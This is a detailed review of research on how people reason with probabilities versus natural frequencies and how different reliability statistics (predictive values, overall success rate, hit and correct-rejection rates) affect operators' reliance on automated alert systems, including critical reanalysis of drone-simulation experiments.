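Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also tested whether natural frequencies help. Sixty students in Salzburg each worked through 15 problems twice, a week apart and in a different version each time. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the true value to within rounding and the student's notes showed a valid method. Students solved 16% of the problems when the three figures were percentages and 46% when they were counts.

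The breast-screening problem can be written in counts. Of every 1,000 women, 10 have cancer. Of those 10, 8 test positive, and so do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. A student adds 8 and 95 to get 103 positive results, then divides 8 by 103. With percentages, she has to multiply 1% by 80%, work out that 99% of women have no cancer, multiply that by 9.6%, add the two products, and divide the first product by the sum.

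The counts already include the base rate, so the solver doesn't have to multiply. There are 95 false alarms to 8 hits only because 990 women are healthy and 10 are ill. She doesn't need to remember that 10 in 1,000 have cancer. If the problem also gives the total of 103 positive results, she only has to divide 8 by 103. Students solved 50% of the problems in that shorter form.

This works only if all the counts come from one group with the right base rate. Suppose a supplier tests the airport scanner on 100 bags with threats and 100 without, and gets 95 alarms from the first group and 5 from the second. An officer who divides 95 by the total of 100 alarms will conclude that 95% of alarms are real. That is true in the supplier's test, but at her airport only 16% of alarms are real.

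Describing groups of people instead of one person isn't enough to help students solve the problems either. In a smaller experiment, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 students some problems worded as "1% of women" and others worded as a single woman's probability of 1%. Of 1,080 answers in all, 60 were correct with the group wording and 66 with the single-person wording. Both wordings used the same percentages, so the students still had to do all the multiplication.

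Medical training doesn't remove the difficulty. For *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (1998), Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf to work out the PPVs of four diagnostic tests. They were right in 10% of cases when given probabilities and 46% when given natural frequencies. Medical students did about as well in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, with 7% and 45% correct over four tasks. Natural frequencies raised the students' share of correct answers by 58 percentage points in one task and about 30 in each of the others.

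Some clinicians have trouble even with the meaning of the two rates. *A qualitative study into the difficulties experienced by healthcare decision makers* reports interviews with people reading a review of a test's accuracy. Several could not recall the definitions of sensitivity and specificity. One family doctor admitted always mixing them up, and another participant had to draw the table of four outcomes before trying to explain them. Clinicians who also taught found the figures easier.

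### Most people still fail

The early studies report more favorable results than later research as a whole. McDowell and Jacobs's full meta-analysis, published in 2017, covered 226 performance estimates from 35 articles. On average, 4% of people solved the problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Their earlier analysis, *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (2016), combined 90 effects from 30 papers. In that analysis, the advantage of natural frequencies was smaller when both versions came with a diagram, and when both gave the shorter set of figures.

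Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many participants who were given counts turned them back into percentages and then got lost in the longer calculation. Weber and colleagues attribute this to German schools, which teach pupils to solve such problems with percentages. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that natural frequencies helped mainly those who were already good with numbers. In Shultz's experiments, frequencies even moved answers further from Bayes' rule.

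Training can raise these figures considerably. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reviews several courses. In one, Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught some people to put percentages into Bayes' rule and others to turn them into natural frequencies. Almost nobody could solve the problems beforehand. Afterwards, about 60% of answers were correct in the rule group and 75–90% in the frequency group. Five weeks later, the rule group had dropped to about 20%, while the frequency group had held its level. But when the experimenters offered a reward, people who had learned the rule stayed at about 70%, and some said they had practised. An employer could teach operators to work out a PPV, though they might need refresher training.

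### Frequencies or visible subsets?

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage explain the advantage of counts partly by evolution. People learned about the world by counting events long before percentages were invented, so the mind should handle counts better. A rival explanation, the nested-sets account, is that counts help because they show which groups are contained in others. For example, it is easy to see that the 8 women with cancer and a positive result are part of the 103 with a positive result. On this view, anything else that makes the subsets visible should help as much. In their 1999 reply to critics, *Overcoming Difficulties in Bayesian Reasoning*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage wrote that nobody disputed the benefit any more, only its cause and limits.

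Diagrams provide some of the best evidence for the nested-sets account. According to Fenwick and colleagues, adding a visual aid to problems stated in probabilities raises the average success rate from 4% to 26%, about the same as for problems stated in counts without a visual aid. With both counts and a visual aid, the rate is 47%. Fenwick and colleagues also describe a training experiment by Sirota and others, who taught one group with frequencies and another with chances, using diagrams for both. The groups improved by similar amounts, and the data were five times as likely if the groups' improvement did not differ as if it did.

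In *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, people reasoned better when they could handle a pack of cards containing the information, even when the problem was stated in probabilities. The improvement was not simply a result of the cards making all the subsets explicit, so seeing the subsets doesn't seem to be the only thing that helps.

The number of steps can't be the whole explanation either. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's shorter percentage version gave the probability of a positive mammogram (10.3%) and the probability of both cancer and a positive mammogram (0.8%), so students only had to divide one by the other. They solved 28% of problems in that form and 50% when the same two figures were given as counts. But the percentage version asked about one woman and the count version about a number of women, so the wording of the question may explain some of the gap. Ayal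 and Beyth-Marom, whose work Fenwick and colleagues also review, found that success depends on both the number of mental steps and how well the question matches the data.

A designer of alert displays doesn't need to settle this dispute. "Of 59 alerts, about 10 are real" uses counts and also shows the real alerts as part of all alerts, and the operator doesn't have to calculate anything.

### From an estimate to an action

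Researchers usually score these problems by whether the answer is exactly right, but an operator can often act correctly on a rough estimate. With the penalties assumed for the airport, the officer should check a flagged bag whenever the chance of a threat is between 1% and 50%. An answer of 30% would be marked wrong on a written test but would lead her to the same action as the true 16%, while an answer of 95% would lead her to a different one. An employer therefore can't use the 4% and 24% rates of correct answers to work out how many operators would respond to alerts correctly.

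Respondents also had far more time than most operators. The Salzburg students averaged about five minutes per problem in their first session and three and a half in their second, and Bar-Hillel allowed about four minutes per question. They didn't have to keep a circle on target, as Schuler's drone operators did, and their answers didn't lead to a hit or a miss. Many had a reason to try hard, since Bar-Hillel's applicants were sitting an exam and Gigerenzer and Hoffrage offered a prize in their smaller experiment. But an operator who hears an alert in the middle of other work may never attempt a calculation, and may go by the last few alerts instead.

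Nearly all of these problems concern a positive result, so they provide little evidence about how people interpret the absence of an alert. The matching error would be to mistake the correct-rejection rate for the NPV. At the airport, this would lead the officer to open every bag that passed without an alert, just as mistaking the overall success rate for the NPV would.

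## The experiment that compared the three formats directly

Written problems reveal little about how an operator uses a statistic while doing other work, and even less about how the operator responds when there is no alert. Du and colleagues studied both in an experiment published in *Human Factors* in 2020. They gave three groups of students the same automated detectors, described the detectors to each group with different statistics, and recorded how the students responded when the detectors gave an alert and when they stayed silent. This still appears to be the only experiment to compare all three formats.

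### The students' task

Sixty-one university students took part for $10 and a possible bonus of $1 to $5. Du and colleagues excluded one student whose tracking performance was more than three standard deviations below the average, leaving 20 for each format.

The students did the drone task that Schuler later reused. In each ten-second trial, they used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while checking four new photographs for threats. In 30% of trials, one photograph showed a person, who counted as a threat. If the detector found a threat, a synthetic voice said "Danger" and a red warning appeared. Students pressed a button if they believed there was a threat, and otherwise did nothing.

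The photographs were on a second display, so to cross-check a message, a student had to leave the tracking display, wait half a second for the photographs to load, look through them and switch back. The circle kept drifting in the meantime. On each trial, students could earn up to 10 points for tracking and up to 5 for the decision about the threat. They earned 5 points for not reporting a threat when there was none. A correct report earned 5 points minus half a point for every second it took, and a wrong decision earned nothing.

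Du and colleagues chose these amounts after a small pilot study. Students in the pilot averaged 8.8 points for tracking when they did nothing else and 5.1 when they also had to look for threats. The amounts were meant to let a student earn about as much from detecting threats as the 3.7 points lost on tracking.

Every student did 50 trials with each of two detectors, in an order that varied between students. The weaker detector was the one from the first worked example, with 13 hits. The stronger one had 14 hits, 1 miss, 4 false alarms and 31 correct rejections.

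Before the trials began, the experimenters taught each student the statistics for his or her group. They showed a table of the four outcomes, explained what the statistics meant, and asked the student to calculate them from a new set of counts. If the student got it wrong, they explained again until the answer was right. They then read out the detector's figures, which stayed on the screen throughout. The experimenters taught the third group what a hit rate was, but not how to turn it into a PPV.

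Nobody told the students the base rate either, which they would have needed to do so. They couldn't infer it from the practice trials, because half of the eight that included the detector contained a threat. But after every trial, the program showed the students whether their decision had been correct and how many points they had earned. A student who paid attention could gradually learn how often alerts and silences were right, regardless of the figures on the screen.

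### Why the format might matter

Du and colleagues expected the predictive values to work best and the hit and correct-rejection rates to work worst. They based this expectation on two properties of a statistic, which they call granularity and directness.

Granularity is how specific a figure is to a particular situation. The overall success rate is one figure for all messages, so it gives an operator no reason to treat silences differently from alerts. The other two formats each have two figures. But the hit and correct-rejection rates are given separately for threats and non-threats, which the operator can't tell apart without looking, so the extra detail is of little use to her.

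Directness is how far an operator can act on a figure without further estimates or calculations. The predictive values are the most direct, because they give the chance that the current message is right. Du and colleagues rank the overall success rate next. An operator who knows that a detector is right 80% of the time can at least decide how much to depend on it in general. The hit and correct-rejection rates come last, because the operator has to find the base rate and then apply Bayes' rule.

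### What the students did

Each cell in the next table gives the weaker detector's value before the slash and the stronger detector's value after it. All values are averages over 20 students.

| | Predictive values | Overall success rate | Hit and correct-rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures shown | PPV 54% / 78%, NPV 92% / 97% | 74% / 90% | Hit rate 87% / 93%, correct-rejection rate 69% / 89% |
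| Blind reliance (silences) | 84% / 91% | 47% / 80% | 38% / 60% |
| Blind compliance (alerts) | 18% / 48% | 32% / 58% | 33% / 55% |
| Trust, from 0 to 100 | 53 / 72 | 53 / 77 | 59 / 70 |
| Correct decisions about threats | 86% / 91% | 84% / 90% | 85% / 90% |
| Detection score, out of 5 | 4.03 / 4.33 | 3.91 / 4.27 | 3.96 / 4.30 |
| Tracking score, out of 10 | 6.95 / 7.91 | 6.66 / 7.87 | 5.97 / 7.08 |
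| Total score, out of 15 | 10.97 / 12.22 | 10.58 / 12.15 | 9.93 / 11.38 |

The format most clearly affected what students did when the detector was silent. With the weaker detector, students who saw the predictive values left 84% of silences unchecked, compared with 47% and 38% in the other groups, and both differences were highly significant. With the stronger detector, they still left significantly more silences unchecked than students who saw the hit and correct-rejection rates. The gap between them and students who saw the overall success rate shrank to 11 percentage points, and Du and colleagues do not report it as significant.

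They conclude that the overall success rate, too, led to more appropriate reliance than the hit and correct-rejection rates. The tests they report for blind reliance don't support this. The two groups differed by 9 points with the weaker detector (standard error about 11) and by 20 points with the stronger one (standard error about 10). Schuler reanalysed the same data without adjusting for the students' tracking skill and reports a significant difference. At most, the overall success rate may have had an advantage with the stronger detector.

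After alerts, the format made no significant difference. With the weaker detector, students who saw the predictive values followed the fewest alerts blindly on average, the opposite of the pattern for silence. The difference was about 15 points, with a standard error of about 10. With 20 students per group, the experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably, so it doesn't show that the format has no effect on compliance.

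Trust didn't differ significantly between the formats either, although students trusted the stronger detector more. Du and colleagues suggest that a single sliding scale may be too crude to show differences in trust, or that students judged the detector by its performance, which was the same for every group. Students could apparently behave very differently when the detector was silent without reporting different levels of trust in it.

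### Where the extra points came from

Students who saw the hit and correct-rejection rates had significantly lower total scores than either of the other groups. With the weaker detector, they averaged 1.04 points per trial less than students who saw the predictive values. Of that difference, 0.98 points came from tracking and only 0.07 from detection (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). The results with the stronger detector were much the same. So the predictive values helped students with tracking, which the detector did not assist, and hardly at all with finding threats.

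Du and colleagues attribute this to cross-checking, since students aren't tracking while they look at the photographs. Schuler's reanalysis reports what share of alerts and silences each group checked, so we can estimate how often they looked. With the weaker detector, the students who saw the predictive values must have looked at the photographs on about 22 trials in 50, compared with about 29 for the overall success rate and 31 for the hit and correct-rejection rates. With the stronger detector, the figures are about 12, 13 and 20, in the same order. The students with the predictive values looked less often entirely because they checked fewer silences. They checked about 4 of the weaker detector's 26 silences, while those with the hit and correct-rejection rates checked about 16.

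If each check lost a student 3.7 tracking points, as the pilot suggests, making nine fewer checks in 50 trials would add about 0.7 points per trial, most of the 0.98-point advantage of the predictive values over the hit and correct-rejection rates. Fewer checks explain less of the advantage of the overall success rate. With the weaker detector, students who saw the overall success rate made only about two fewer checks than those who saw the hit and correct-rejection rates. That would add 0.14 points per trial, but they scored 0.69 points more for tracking. They may have looked through the photographs more quickly or been better at tracking. Du and colleagues adjusted their tests for each student's last ten practice trials, but ten trials are a rough measure of skill.

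Students who saw the predictive values did not have significantly higher total scores than those who saw the overall success rate. The two groups' averages differed by 0.39 points with the weaker detector and 0.07 with the stronger one. When Du and colleagues compared each group with the students who saw the hit and correct-rejection rates, the p-value was 0.008 for the overall success rate and 0.014 for the predictive values. This suggests that, after adjusting for tracking skill, the overall success rate group did at least as well as the predictive values group. The pairwise tests in the original paper show the predictive values group outperforming only the hit and correct-rejection group, although Schuler writes that it outperformed the others.

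Checking improved decisions about threats when the detector was weak. The weaker detector alone was right in 74% of trials, and the students who used it were right in about 85%. The stronger detector alone was right in 90%, and the students who used it were right in 90–91%, so they gained almost no accuracy by looking at the photographs on 12 to 20 trials in 50. Part of the reason seems to be that students sometimes made the wrong decision even after checking. If they were equally likely to check true and false messages, 7–9% of the trials on which they looked at the photographs ended in a wrong decision.

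The benefit may also depend on having other work to do. In the experiment described in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants had no second task, and information about the automation's confidence did not help them use it more accurately. The paper suggests that people may depend more on such information when a second task leaves them less time to verify the advice.

### The figure on the screen

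Students generally followed the detector's message without looking more often when the figure they saw was higher. For the weaker detector, blind reliance was 84% with an NPV of 92%, 47% with an overall success rate of 74%, and 38% with a correct-rejection rate of 69%. For alerts, blind compliance was 18% with a PPV of 54%, 32% with an overall success rate of 74%, and 33% with a hit rate of 87%.

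One explanation is that people read whatever figure they are given as the chance that the current message is right. This is an inference from the averages, and Du and colleagues did not test it. If it is correct, students treated the hit rate as a PPV, as many people do in written problems, and the correct-rejection rate as an NPV, a confusion those problems rarely test. The weaker detector's correct-rejection rate is well below its NPV, so students who confused the two would have checked far more often than they needed to when the detector was silent.

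The results for the stronger detector fit less well. For silence, blind reliance was 91%, 80% and 60% for figures of 97%, 90% and 89%, so the order is still right. But the one-point difference between the last two figures can't explain a 20-point difference in reliance. For alerts, blind compliance was 48%, 58% and 55% for figures of 78%, 90% and 93%. Compliance was therefore lower at 93% than at 90%, though the difference is well within chance.

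Some groups may have had more students who liked looking at photographs. Comparing each group's response to silence with its own response to alerts removes much of that problem.

| Detector | Format | Figure for silence minus figure for alerts | Blind reliance minus blind compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Hit and correct-rejection rates | −18 points | 5 points |
| Weaker | Overall success rate | 0 points | 15 points |
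| Weaker | Predictive values | 38 points | 66 points |
| Stronger | Hit and correct-rejection rates | −4 points | 5 points |
| Stronger | Overall success rate | 0 points | 21 points |
| Stronger | Predictive values | 19 points | 43 points |

For both detectors, the more reliable the figures made silences look compared with alerts, the more the students relied on silences over alerts. But the figures can't have been the only influence, because students who saw a single overall success rate still relied on silences more than they complied with alerts, by 15 and 21 points. They had probably noticed from the feedback that silences were right more often. They may also have felt safer doing nothing without looking than reporting a threat without looking.

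Alternatively, students given the hit and correct-rejection rates may have realised that these figures didn't answer their question, and checked for themselves. That would explain why they checked so often when the stronger detector was silent, but not why they followed alerts blindly about as often as the students who saw the overall success rate. Du and colleagues asked the students how reliable they thought the detector was. The answers might have helped to decide between these explanations, but the paper leaves them out as less relevant to its research question.

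### Changes over fifty trials

Schuler divided each block of 50 trials into halves to see whether students changed their behaviour as they gained experience. Most averages barely changed. The main exception was a rise in blind compliance, from 36% to 59%, among students who saw the predictive values of the stronger detector. In the other two groups, blind compliance fell slightly, from 59% to 53% and from 57% to 52%. Schuler describes the rise but reports no separate test of it, and across all groups the change between halves was not significant.

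If the rise is real, students may first have taken a PPV of 78% as a reason to look, then learned that looking lost them more points than it gained. Their average total score did go up, from 12.1 to 12.3 points per trial. If their behavior changed in this way, the 48% figure for the whole block would not describe it at either the start or the end.

Schuler also counted the students who gave the same response to at least 90% of alerts or silences. In the second half with the weaker detector, 14 of the 20 students who saw the predictive values relied blindly on nearly every silence. Only 2 did so with the overall success rate and 5 with the hit and correct-rejection rates. In that last group, 11 students checked nearly every silence, up from 6 in the first half, even though a threat was present in only one silence in 13. The group's average blind reliance of 38% therefore comes mostly from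 combining students who nearly always checked with students who hardly ever did.

Of the 20 students who saw the weaker detector's predictive values, 11 checked nearly every alert in the second half and 14 relied on nearly every silence, so at least 5 did both. Checking alerts but relying on silences is a reasonable response to a PPV of 54% and an NPV of 92%. This group also ignored 8–9% of alerts without looking, compared with 2–4% in the other groups, though the difference between formats was only marginally significant. Ignoring these alerts was slightly more likely to be wrong than acting on them, since just over half were real.

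### What the result depends on

Du and colleagues judge the students' behaviour by how closely their response rates matched the predictive values, but matching those values generally doesn't give the best results. The points students could earn are a better guide. A student who followed every message blindly, reported threats within a second and tracked as well as the pilot students did when tracking was their only task would have scored about 12.4 points per trial with the weaker detector and 13.2 with the stronger one. Every group's average was lower. By this measure, all three groups checked too much, and showing students the predictive values reduced unnecessary checks of silences but not of alerts. Some students told the experimenters that tracking was boring and they preferred looking at the photographs, so they may not have been trying only to earn points.

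Other penalties could reverse the ranking of the formats. In the airport example, a miss is 100 times as bad as a check, so the operator should leave a silence unchecked only if the NPV is above 99%. Neither detector reaches that, which means the right policy is to check every silence. The students who saw the hit and correct-rejection rates checked the most silences and would have come closest to it. Predictive values led students to check fewer silences, but the experiment doesn't show whether people who see them would check more when a miss is more serious.

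The alert threshold also matters. Both detectors used a lenient one, which kept misses rare and the NPV high. With the stricter threshold of +0.25, the weaker detector's NPV, correct-rejection rate and overall success rate would all lie between 80% and 86%. If students respond mainly to the size of the percentage, the format would then make much less difference to how often they check when there is no alert.

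Threats were also far more common in the experiment than most real events are. Du and colleagues expect predictive values to help even more at a lower base rate, because the detector would be silent most of the time and the main benefit came from silences. That is plausible, but the figures suggest a different outcome. For the airport scanner at a base rate of 1%, the NPV is 99.9% and the hit rate, correct-rejection rate and overall success rate are all 95%, so every format would encourage the officer to trust a silence. The formats would differ far more for alerts, where she would see either a PPV of 16% or a figure of 95%. The largest effect might then be on compliance, where this experiment found no significant difference.

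The students were novices who had used each detector for only 50 trials. In Schuler's own experiment with the same simulation, behaviour tended to level off only around or after that point. A security officer with years of experience may have a good idea of the base rate and of how often alerts are false, and so need a printed figure less. Unlike these students, though, she seldom learns within seconds whether each decision was right, so she might depend on the figure more than they did.

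Finally, Du and colleagues had no group of students who saw no statistic, so their results can't show whether the predictive values raised blind reliance to 84% or the hit and correct-rejection rates lowered it to 38%. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* reports that people who knew an automated target recognition system's false-alarm rate trusted it more than people who didn't, so disclosure may affect trust even if the choice of format does not.

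## Experiments that disclosed one statistic or none

Other researchers have tested whether disclosure helps at all by giving some participants a single statistic about an automated aid and giving the rest none. Their results depend on which statistic they chose and on how much the uninformed participants could learn on their own.

### Overall success rate

In an experiment that Dzindolet, Pierce, Beck and Dawe published in 2002, participants judged whether each of 200 slides of military terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. Some had help from an automated aid and others from a human one. After the last slide, half of the participants learned how many errors their aid had made in total, which amounts to its overall success rate. All participants then rated their aid and chose whether to rely on it for ten slides drawn at random from the 200. According to Du and colleagues, those who knew the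 error total rated their aid more favourably, whether it was automated or human.

Disclosure came only after the last slide, so it can't have changed how the two halves experienced the aid. But deciding about slides one has already seen is very different from deciding whether to check an alert in the middle of other work. People also can't tell from an error total whether to distrust the aid when it reports a sighting or when it reports none.

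An accuracy figure is more useful if it describes one source of messages instead of a whole system. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, asked participants to supervise four simulated drones, whose software labelled targets as enemy or friendly. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, describes an experiment with the same design and 161 students. For some students, all four drones were always right. For the others, three were always right and one was right 70% of the time. Students could accept a label without checking it or look at a photograph of the target for up to 2.5 seconds. Informed students learned each drone's accuracy before they started and received feedback after every response, while uninformed students got neither.

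A student who believed the figures had no reason to look at photographs from a perfect drone. If the four drones handled equal numbers of targets, their combined success rate would be 92.5%, which is too low for three of them and far too high for the fourth. Reporting a separate figure for each drone avoids that problem, but it doesn't show whether the weak drone's "enemy" labels are right more often than its "friendly" ones.

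Uninformed students with a faulty drone trusted all four drones about equally and checked them about equally often. Informed students' trust matched each drone's real accuracy more closely. Shaw nevertheless concludes that the information didn't improve performance, and that the faulty drone still affected how students dealt with the perfect ones. He also describes earlier research in which people who knew that some aids were perfect made better decisions, but still mostly treated all the aids alike.

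Accounts of this work seem to disagree. Du and colleagues cite the 2016 paper as evidence that people perform better when they know the overall success rate. Walliser and colleagues report that participants who had one inaccurate drone and received performance information were less accurate, checked more and trusted the perfect drones less. These results would make sense if the comparison was with people whose drones were all perfect, because a faulty drone will cause mistakes whether or not anyone discloses its accuracy. A better test of disclosure compares informed and uninformed students who had the same faulty drone. In that comparison, Shaw found that the informed students were only slightly more accurate, and the clearer benefit was in their trust. Even that benefit may have come from the feedback rather than the accuracy figures.

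A stated success rate may matter less once people have used a system for a while. In an experiment that Barg-Walkow and Rogers published in 2016, participants managed a simulated warehouse over two or four days, matching bar codes and dispatching trucks with advice from an aid that was right 75% of the time. Before they began, they received a statement about the aid's reliability, which was correct, overstated or understated. According to Schuler, compliance and reliance both rose as the experiment went on, and the statements had no effect on either.

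Participants may have learned from the aid's performance and forgotten the statement, or they may never have taken it seriously. If they learned from experience, the result wouldn't apply to an operator who rarely finds out whether an alert was right, because she would have little evidence to correct a false figure.

People also tend to correct their beliefs about an AI's accuracy slowly. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied 240 people who made 7,200 decisions about whether to accept an AI system's output or act independently. The tasks were grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about images, and the AI had a different fixed accuracy in each. As participants gained experience, they changed their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires.

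Suppose a supplier falsely claims a 95% success rate, and a user believes it as firmly as if she had seen the system succeed in 19 cases out of 20. She then sees it succeed in 75 of the next 100 cases. If she gives every case equal weight, her estimate drops to (19 + 75) / 120, or 78%. If she gives each new case half weight, her estimate drops to 81%. So even a slow learner would lose most of the false belief within 100 cases, provided she sees how they turn out. This would be consistent with what Barg-Walkow and Rogers found over several days.

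In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, whether participants accepted the AI's output depended mainly on their beliefs about accuracy. A stated figure could therefore change behaviour if people believed it. Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next, so the figure's influence might spread. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3–4 points higher. Quoting a scanner's accuracy for guns might likewise make officers trust it more with explosives, even if nobody has tested it on explosives.

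Biswas and colleagues also cite earlier research in which users gave an automated system's visible failures more weight than its successes. That could explain why Dzindolet's participants thought better of their aid once they knew how many errors it had made. If so, telling people the total would improve their opinion of an aid only when it had made fewer errors than they thought.

### Hit rate

In 2004, Bagheri and Jamieson disclosed what was essentially a hit rate, as Du and colleagues point out. Participants in a flight simulation had three tasks at once: tracking, managing fuel and monitoring a set of gauges. Automation monitored the gauges and reset any that showed an abnormal reading, but sometimes it missed one, and the participant was supposed to step in. Du and colleagues report that participants learned the automation's reliability was either "Slightly under 100%" or "Slightly above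 50%". The experiment produced no evidence that disclosing this figure improved trust or performance.

The uninformed participants came from an earlier study, so any difference between the two studies in participants or procedure could have hidden a benefit or created a false one. The experiment is also weak evidence about hit and correct-rejection rates as a pair, because the informed participants received only the hit rate.

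Even so, the hit rate might not have helped, because a participant busy with the other tasks needs to know how often a glance at the gauges would reveal a fault that the automation had missed. That frequency is the base rate of faults multiplied by the share that the automation misses. If 2% of glances fall on a faulty gauge, a hit rate of 50% leaves an uncorrected fault in one glance out of 100, and a hit rate of 99% leaves one in 5,000. If faults are ten times as common, the figures are one in 10 and one in 500. A participant who knows only the hit rate can tell that one version of the automation needs more attention than the other, but not how much attention either needs.

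In this task, leaving the gauges alone resembles relying on silence. The automation corrected the faults it found, so operators had no alert to comply with, and the result provides no evidence about how a hit rate affects people's response to one.

### Predictive values

The evidence is more favourable for predictive values. In 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands published an experiment in which participants used a combat identification aid to tell friend from foe. The aid was always right when it identified a soldier as a friend, but a soldier it labelled "unknown" could be friendly, hostile or neutral. Schuler describes six conditions, in which participants had no aid, an aid that was 67% reliable or one that was 80% reliable, and either did or didn't receive information about it. The informed participants, who learned the PPV, relied on the aid more appropriately than the uninformed participants.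 Du and colleagues report that disclosure also had a positive effect on trust.

Predictive values suit this aid particularly well. Only its "unknown" answers are uncertain, so one figure is enough to describe that uncertainty. An overall success rate would obscure the difference in reliability between the two answers.

But the experiment didn't give anyone an overall success rate. It provides evidence that a PPV is better than no information for this kind of aid, but not that it is better than another statistic.

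Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson followed this up in 2011 by testing four displays of predictive values on the same kind of task. Each display was a pie chart or a random mesh pattern, either integrated with other information or separate from it. According to Du and colleagues, participants relied on the aid more appropriately and told targets apart better with the integrated display and with the random mesh. The format and placement of a predictive value can therefore affect how people use it, so an experiment that finds a benefit from one statistic may partly be measuring the quality of its display.

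### Percentages, frequencies or no information

Schuler followed the three-format experiment with one that included an uninformed group. It used the same drone simulation but twice as many trials per detector. The detector had 40 hits, 20 false alarms, 10 misses and 30 correct rejections, which gives a PPV of 67% and an NPV of 75%. The students were split into three groups of 26. One group saw these predictive values as percentages, another saw them as frequencies, and the third received no information about the detector in advance. Students earned $20 plus a bonus of $2.50 to $10.

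The table shows each group's averages for successive quarters of 25 trials. The total score is per trial.

| | Trials 1–25 | Trials 26–50 | Trials 51–75 | Trials 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blind reliance (silences)** | | | | |
| No information | 28% | 32% | 35% | 42% |
| Percentages | 29% | 39% | 50% | 51% |
| Frequencies | 48% | 52% | 57% | 54% |
| **Blind compliance (alerts)** | | | | |
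| No information | 33% | 43% | 48% | 55% |
| Percentages | 30% | 40% | 57% | 57% |
| Frequencies | 27% | 46% | 56% | 55% |
| **Total score, out of 15** | | | | |
| No information | 9.4 | 10.2 | 10.7 | 11.1 |
| Percentages | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 11.2 |
| Frequencies | 9.7 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.3 |

The groups behaved much alike after alerts. When there was no alert, students who saw frequencies began with far more blind reliance than the others, but students who saw percentages had nearly caught up by the third quarter. The uninformed students' reliance rose more slowly and was still rising at the end. Over the whole experiment, however, the groups didn't differ significantly in reliance (p = 0.13) or total score.

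Schuler suggests that students who received information adapted faster. The averages for silence fit that description, but he reports no significant interaction between format and quarter to support it. The frequency group's lead in the first quarter is about twice its standard error, but a reader who looks for the largest gap across three groups and four quarters is likely to find one of that size by chance.

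The experiment could also have missed real effects. Students differed so much that it would take roughly 150 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 12-point gap in last-quarter reliance between the frequencies and no-information groups. For total scores, if the spread that Schuler reports is a standard deviation, as its size suggests, the standard error of the difference between two groups is about half a point per trial. A one-point advantage, like that of predictive values over hit and correct-rejection rates in the earlier experiment, would have been barely detectable.

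One result does appear to favour frequencies, but the evidence for it is weaker than Schuler reports. In the last quarter, 10 of the 26 students who saw frequencies relied blindly on at least 90% of silences, compared with 5 who saw percentages and 4 who had no information. Schuler reports a significant difference between the groups in how many did this (p < 0.001). His test statistic matches the one obtained by adding up the counts from all four quarters, which includes each student four times. The test assumes that every count comes from a different person, so the p-value is far too small. For the last quarter alone, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.12.

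Frequencies might not help here as they do in written problems, because students in both informed groups already had the predictive values and didn't need to calculate anything.

The data for the uninformed group came from Schuler's earlier experiment with five detectors. He states that he assigned the 78 students to their groups at random, but he can't have done so for all three groups in the usual sense if he had already collected the data for one of them. He also gives the size of each group in the earlier experiment as 25, not 26. The comparison between percentages and frequencies doesn't involve the uninformed group, so it is more reliable than the comparison of either format with no information.

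Some students ignored alerts without looking at the photographs, and those who had received information did this more often. Over the four quarters, students ignored an average of about 2% of alerts when given no information, 4% when given percentages and 6% when given frequencies, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05). In the three-format experiment, too, students who saw the weaker detector's predictive values ignored more alerts than the other groups. Learning that a third or more of alerts are false may lead some people to dismiss a few, even though each alert is more likely to be right than wrong.

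Schuler chose predictive values near 70% because he expected students to follow a very good detector and ignore a very poor one whatever information they had. In a review of earlier experiments, he had identified 70% as roughly the threshold between following a detector and checking it. But near this threshold, even students who knew the exact figures might not know what to do with them.

Based on the points available, students should have followed every message without checking, unless checks took very little time away from tracking. A check could gain them at most 1.7 points on average after an alert and 1.25 after silence. All three groups checked about two-thirds of alerts in the first quarter and 40–43% in the last. Their accuracy after alerts fell from 80–84% to 74–77%, while their tracking score rose from just under 6 points to 7.7. Practice must account for some of that rise, but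 the time saved on checks probably helped.

Neither predictive value showed students how many points a check would gain or lose them. They could learn this from their scores after each trial, whether or not they had seen a statistic, which may be why the groups ended up so similar.

### Why these results can't rank the formats

Du and colleagues saw a pattern in the earlier studies: disclosing the overall success rate or the predictive values tends to help, and disclosing hit rates doesn't. The pattern agrees with the results of their own experiment, but the earlier studies are weak independent support for those results because each compared one statistic with no information, under conditions that could make almost any statistic look useful or useless.

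The two drone-simulation experiments show how much the detector itself matters. Students did the same task in both. Among those who saw predictive values as percentages, blind reliance was 84% when the NPV was 92%. In the follow-up, where the NPV was 75%, it was only 29% in the first quarter and 51% in the last. Most of the gap probably comes from the detectors, since people have less reason to rely on silences that are wrong a quarter of the time. The gap is as large as the one Du and colleagues found between predictive values and hit and correct-rejection rates. If two research groups had tested different statistics on these two detectors, they could easily have mistaken the effect of the detector for an effect of the statistic.

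The follow-up also casts doubt on a simple explanation of the original result, that people rely more on whichever message has the higher figure. Students who saw percentages knew that silences were right more often than alerts, 75% against 67%, yet their blind reliance was no higher than their blind compliance in any quarter. The eight-point difference may have been too small to matter to them, since the difference was 38 points with the weaker detector in the original experiment.

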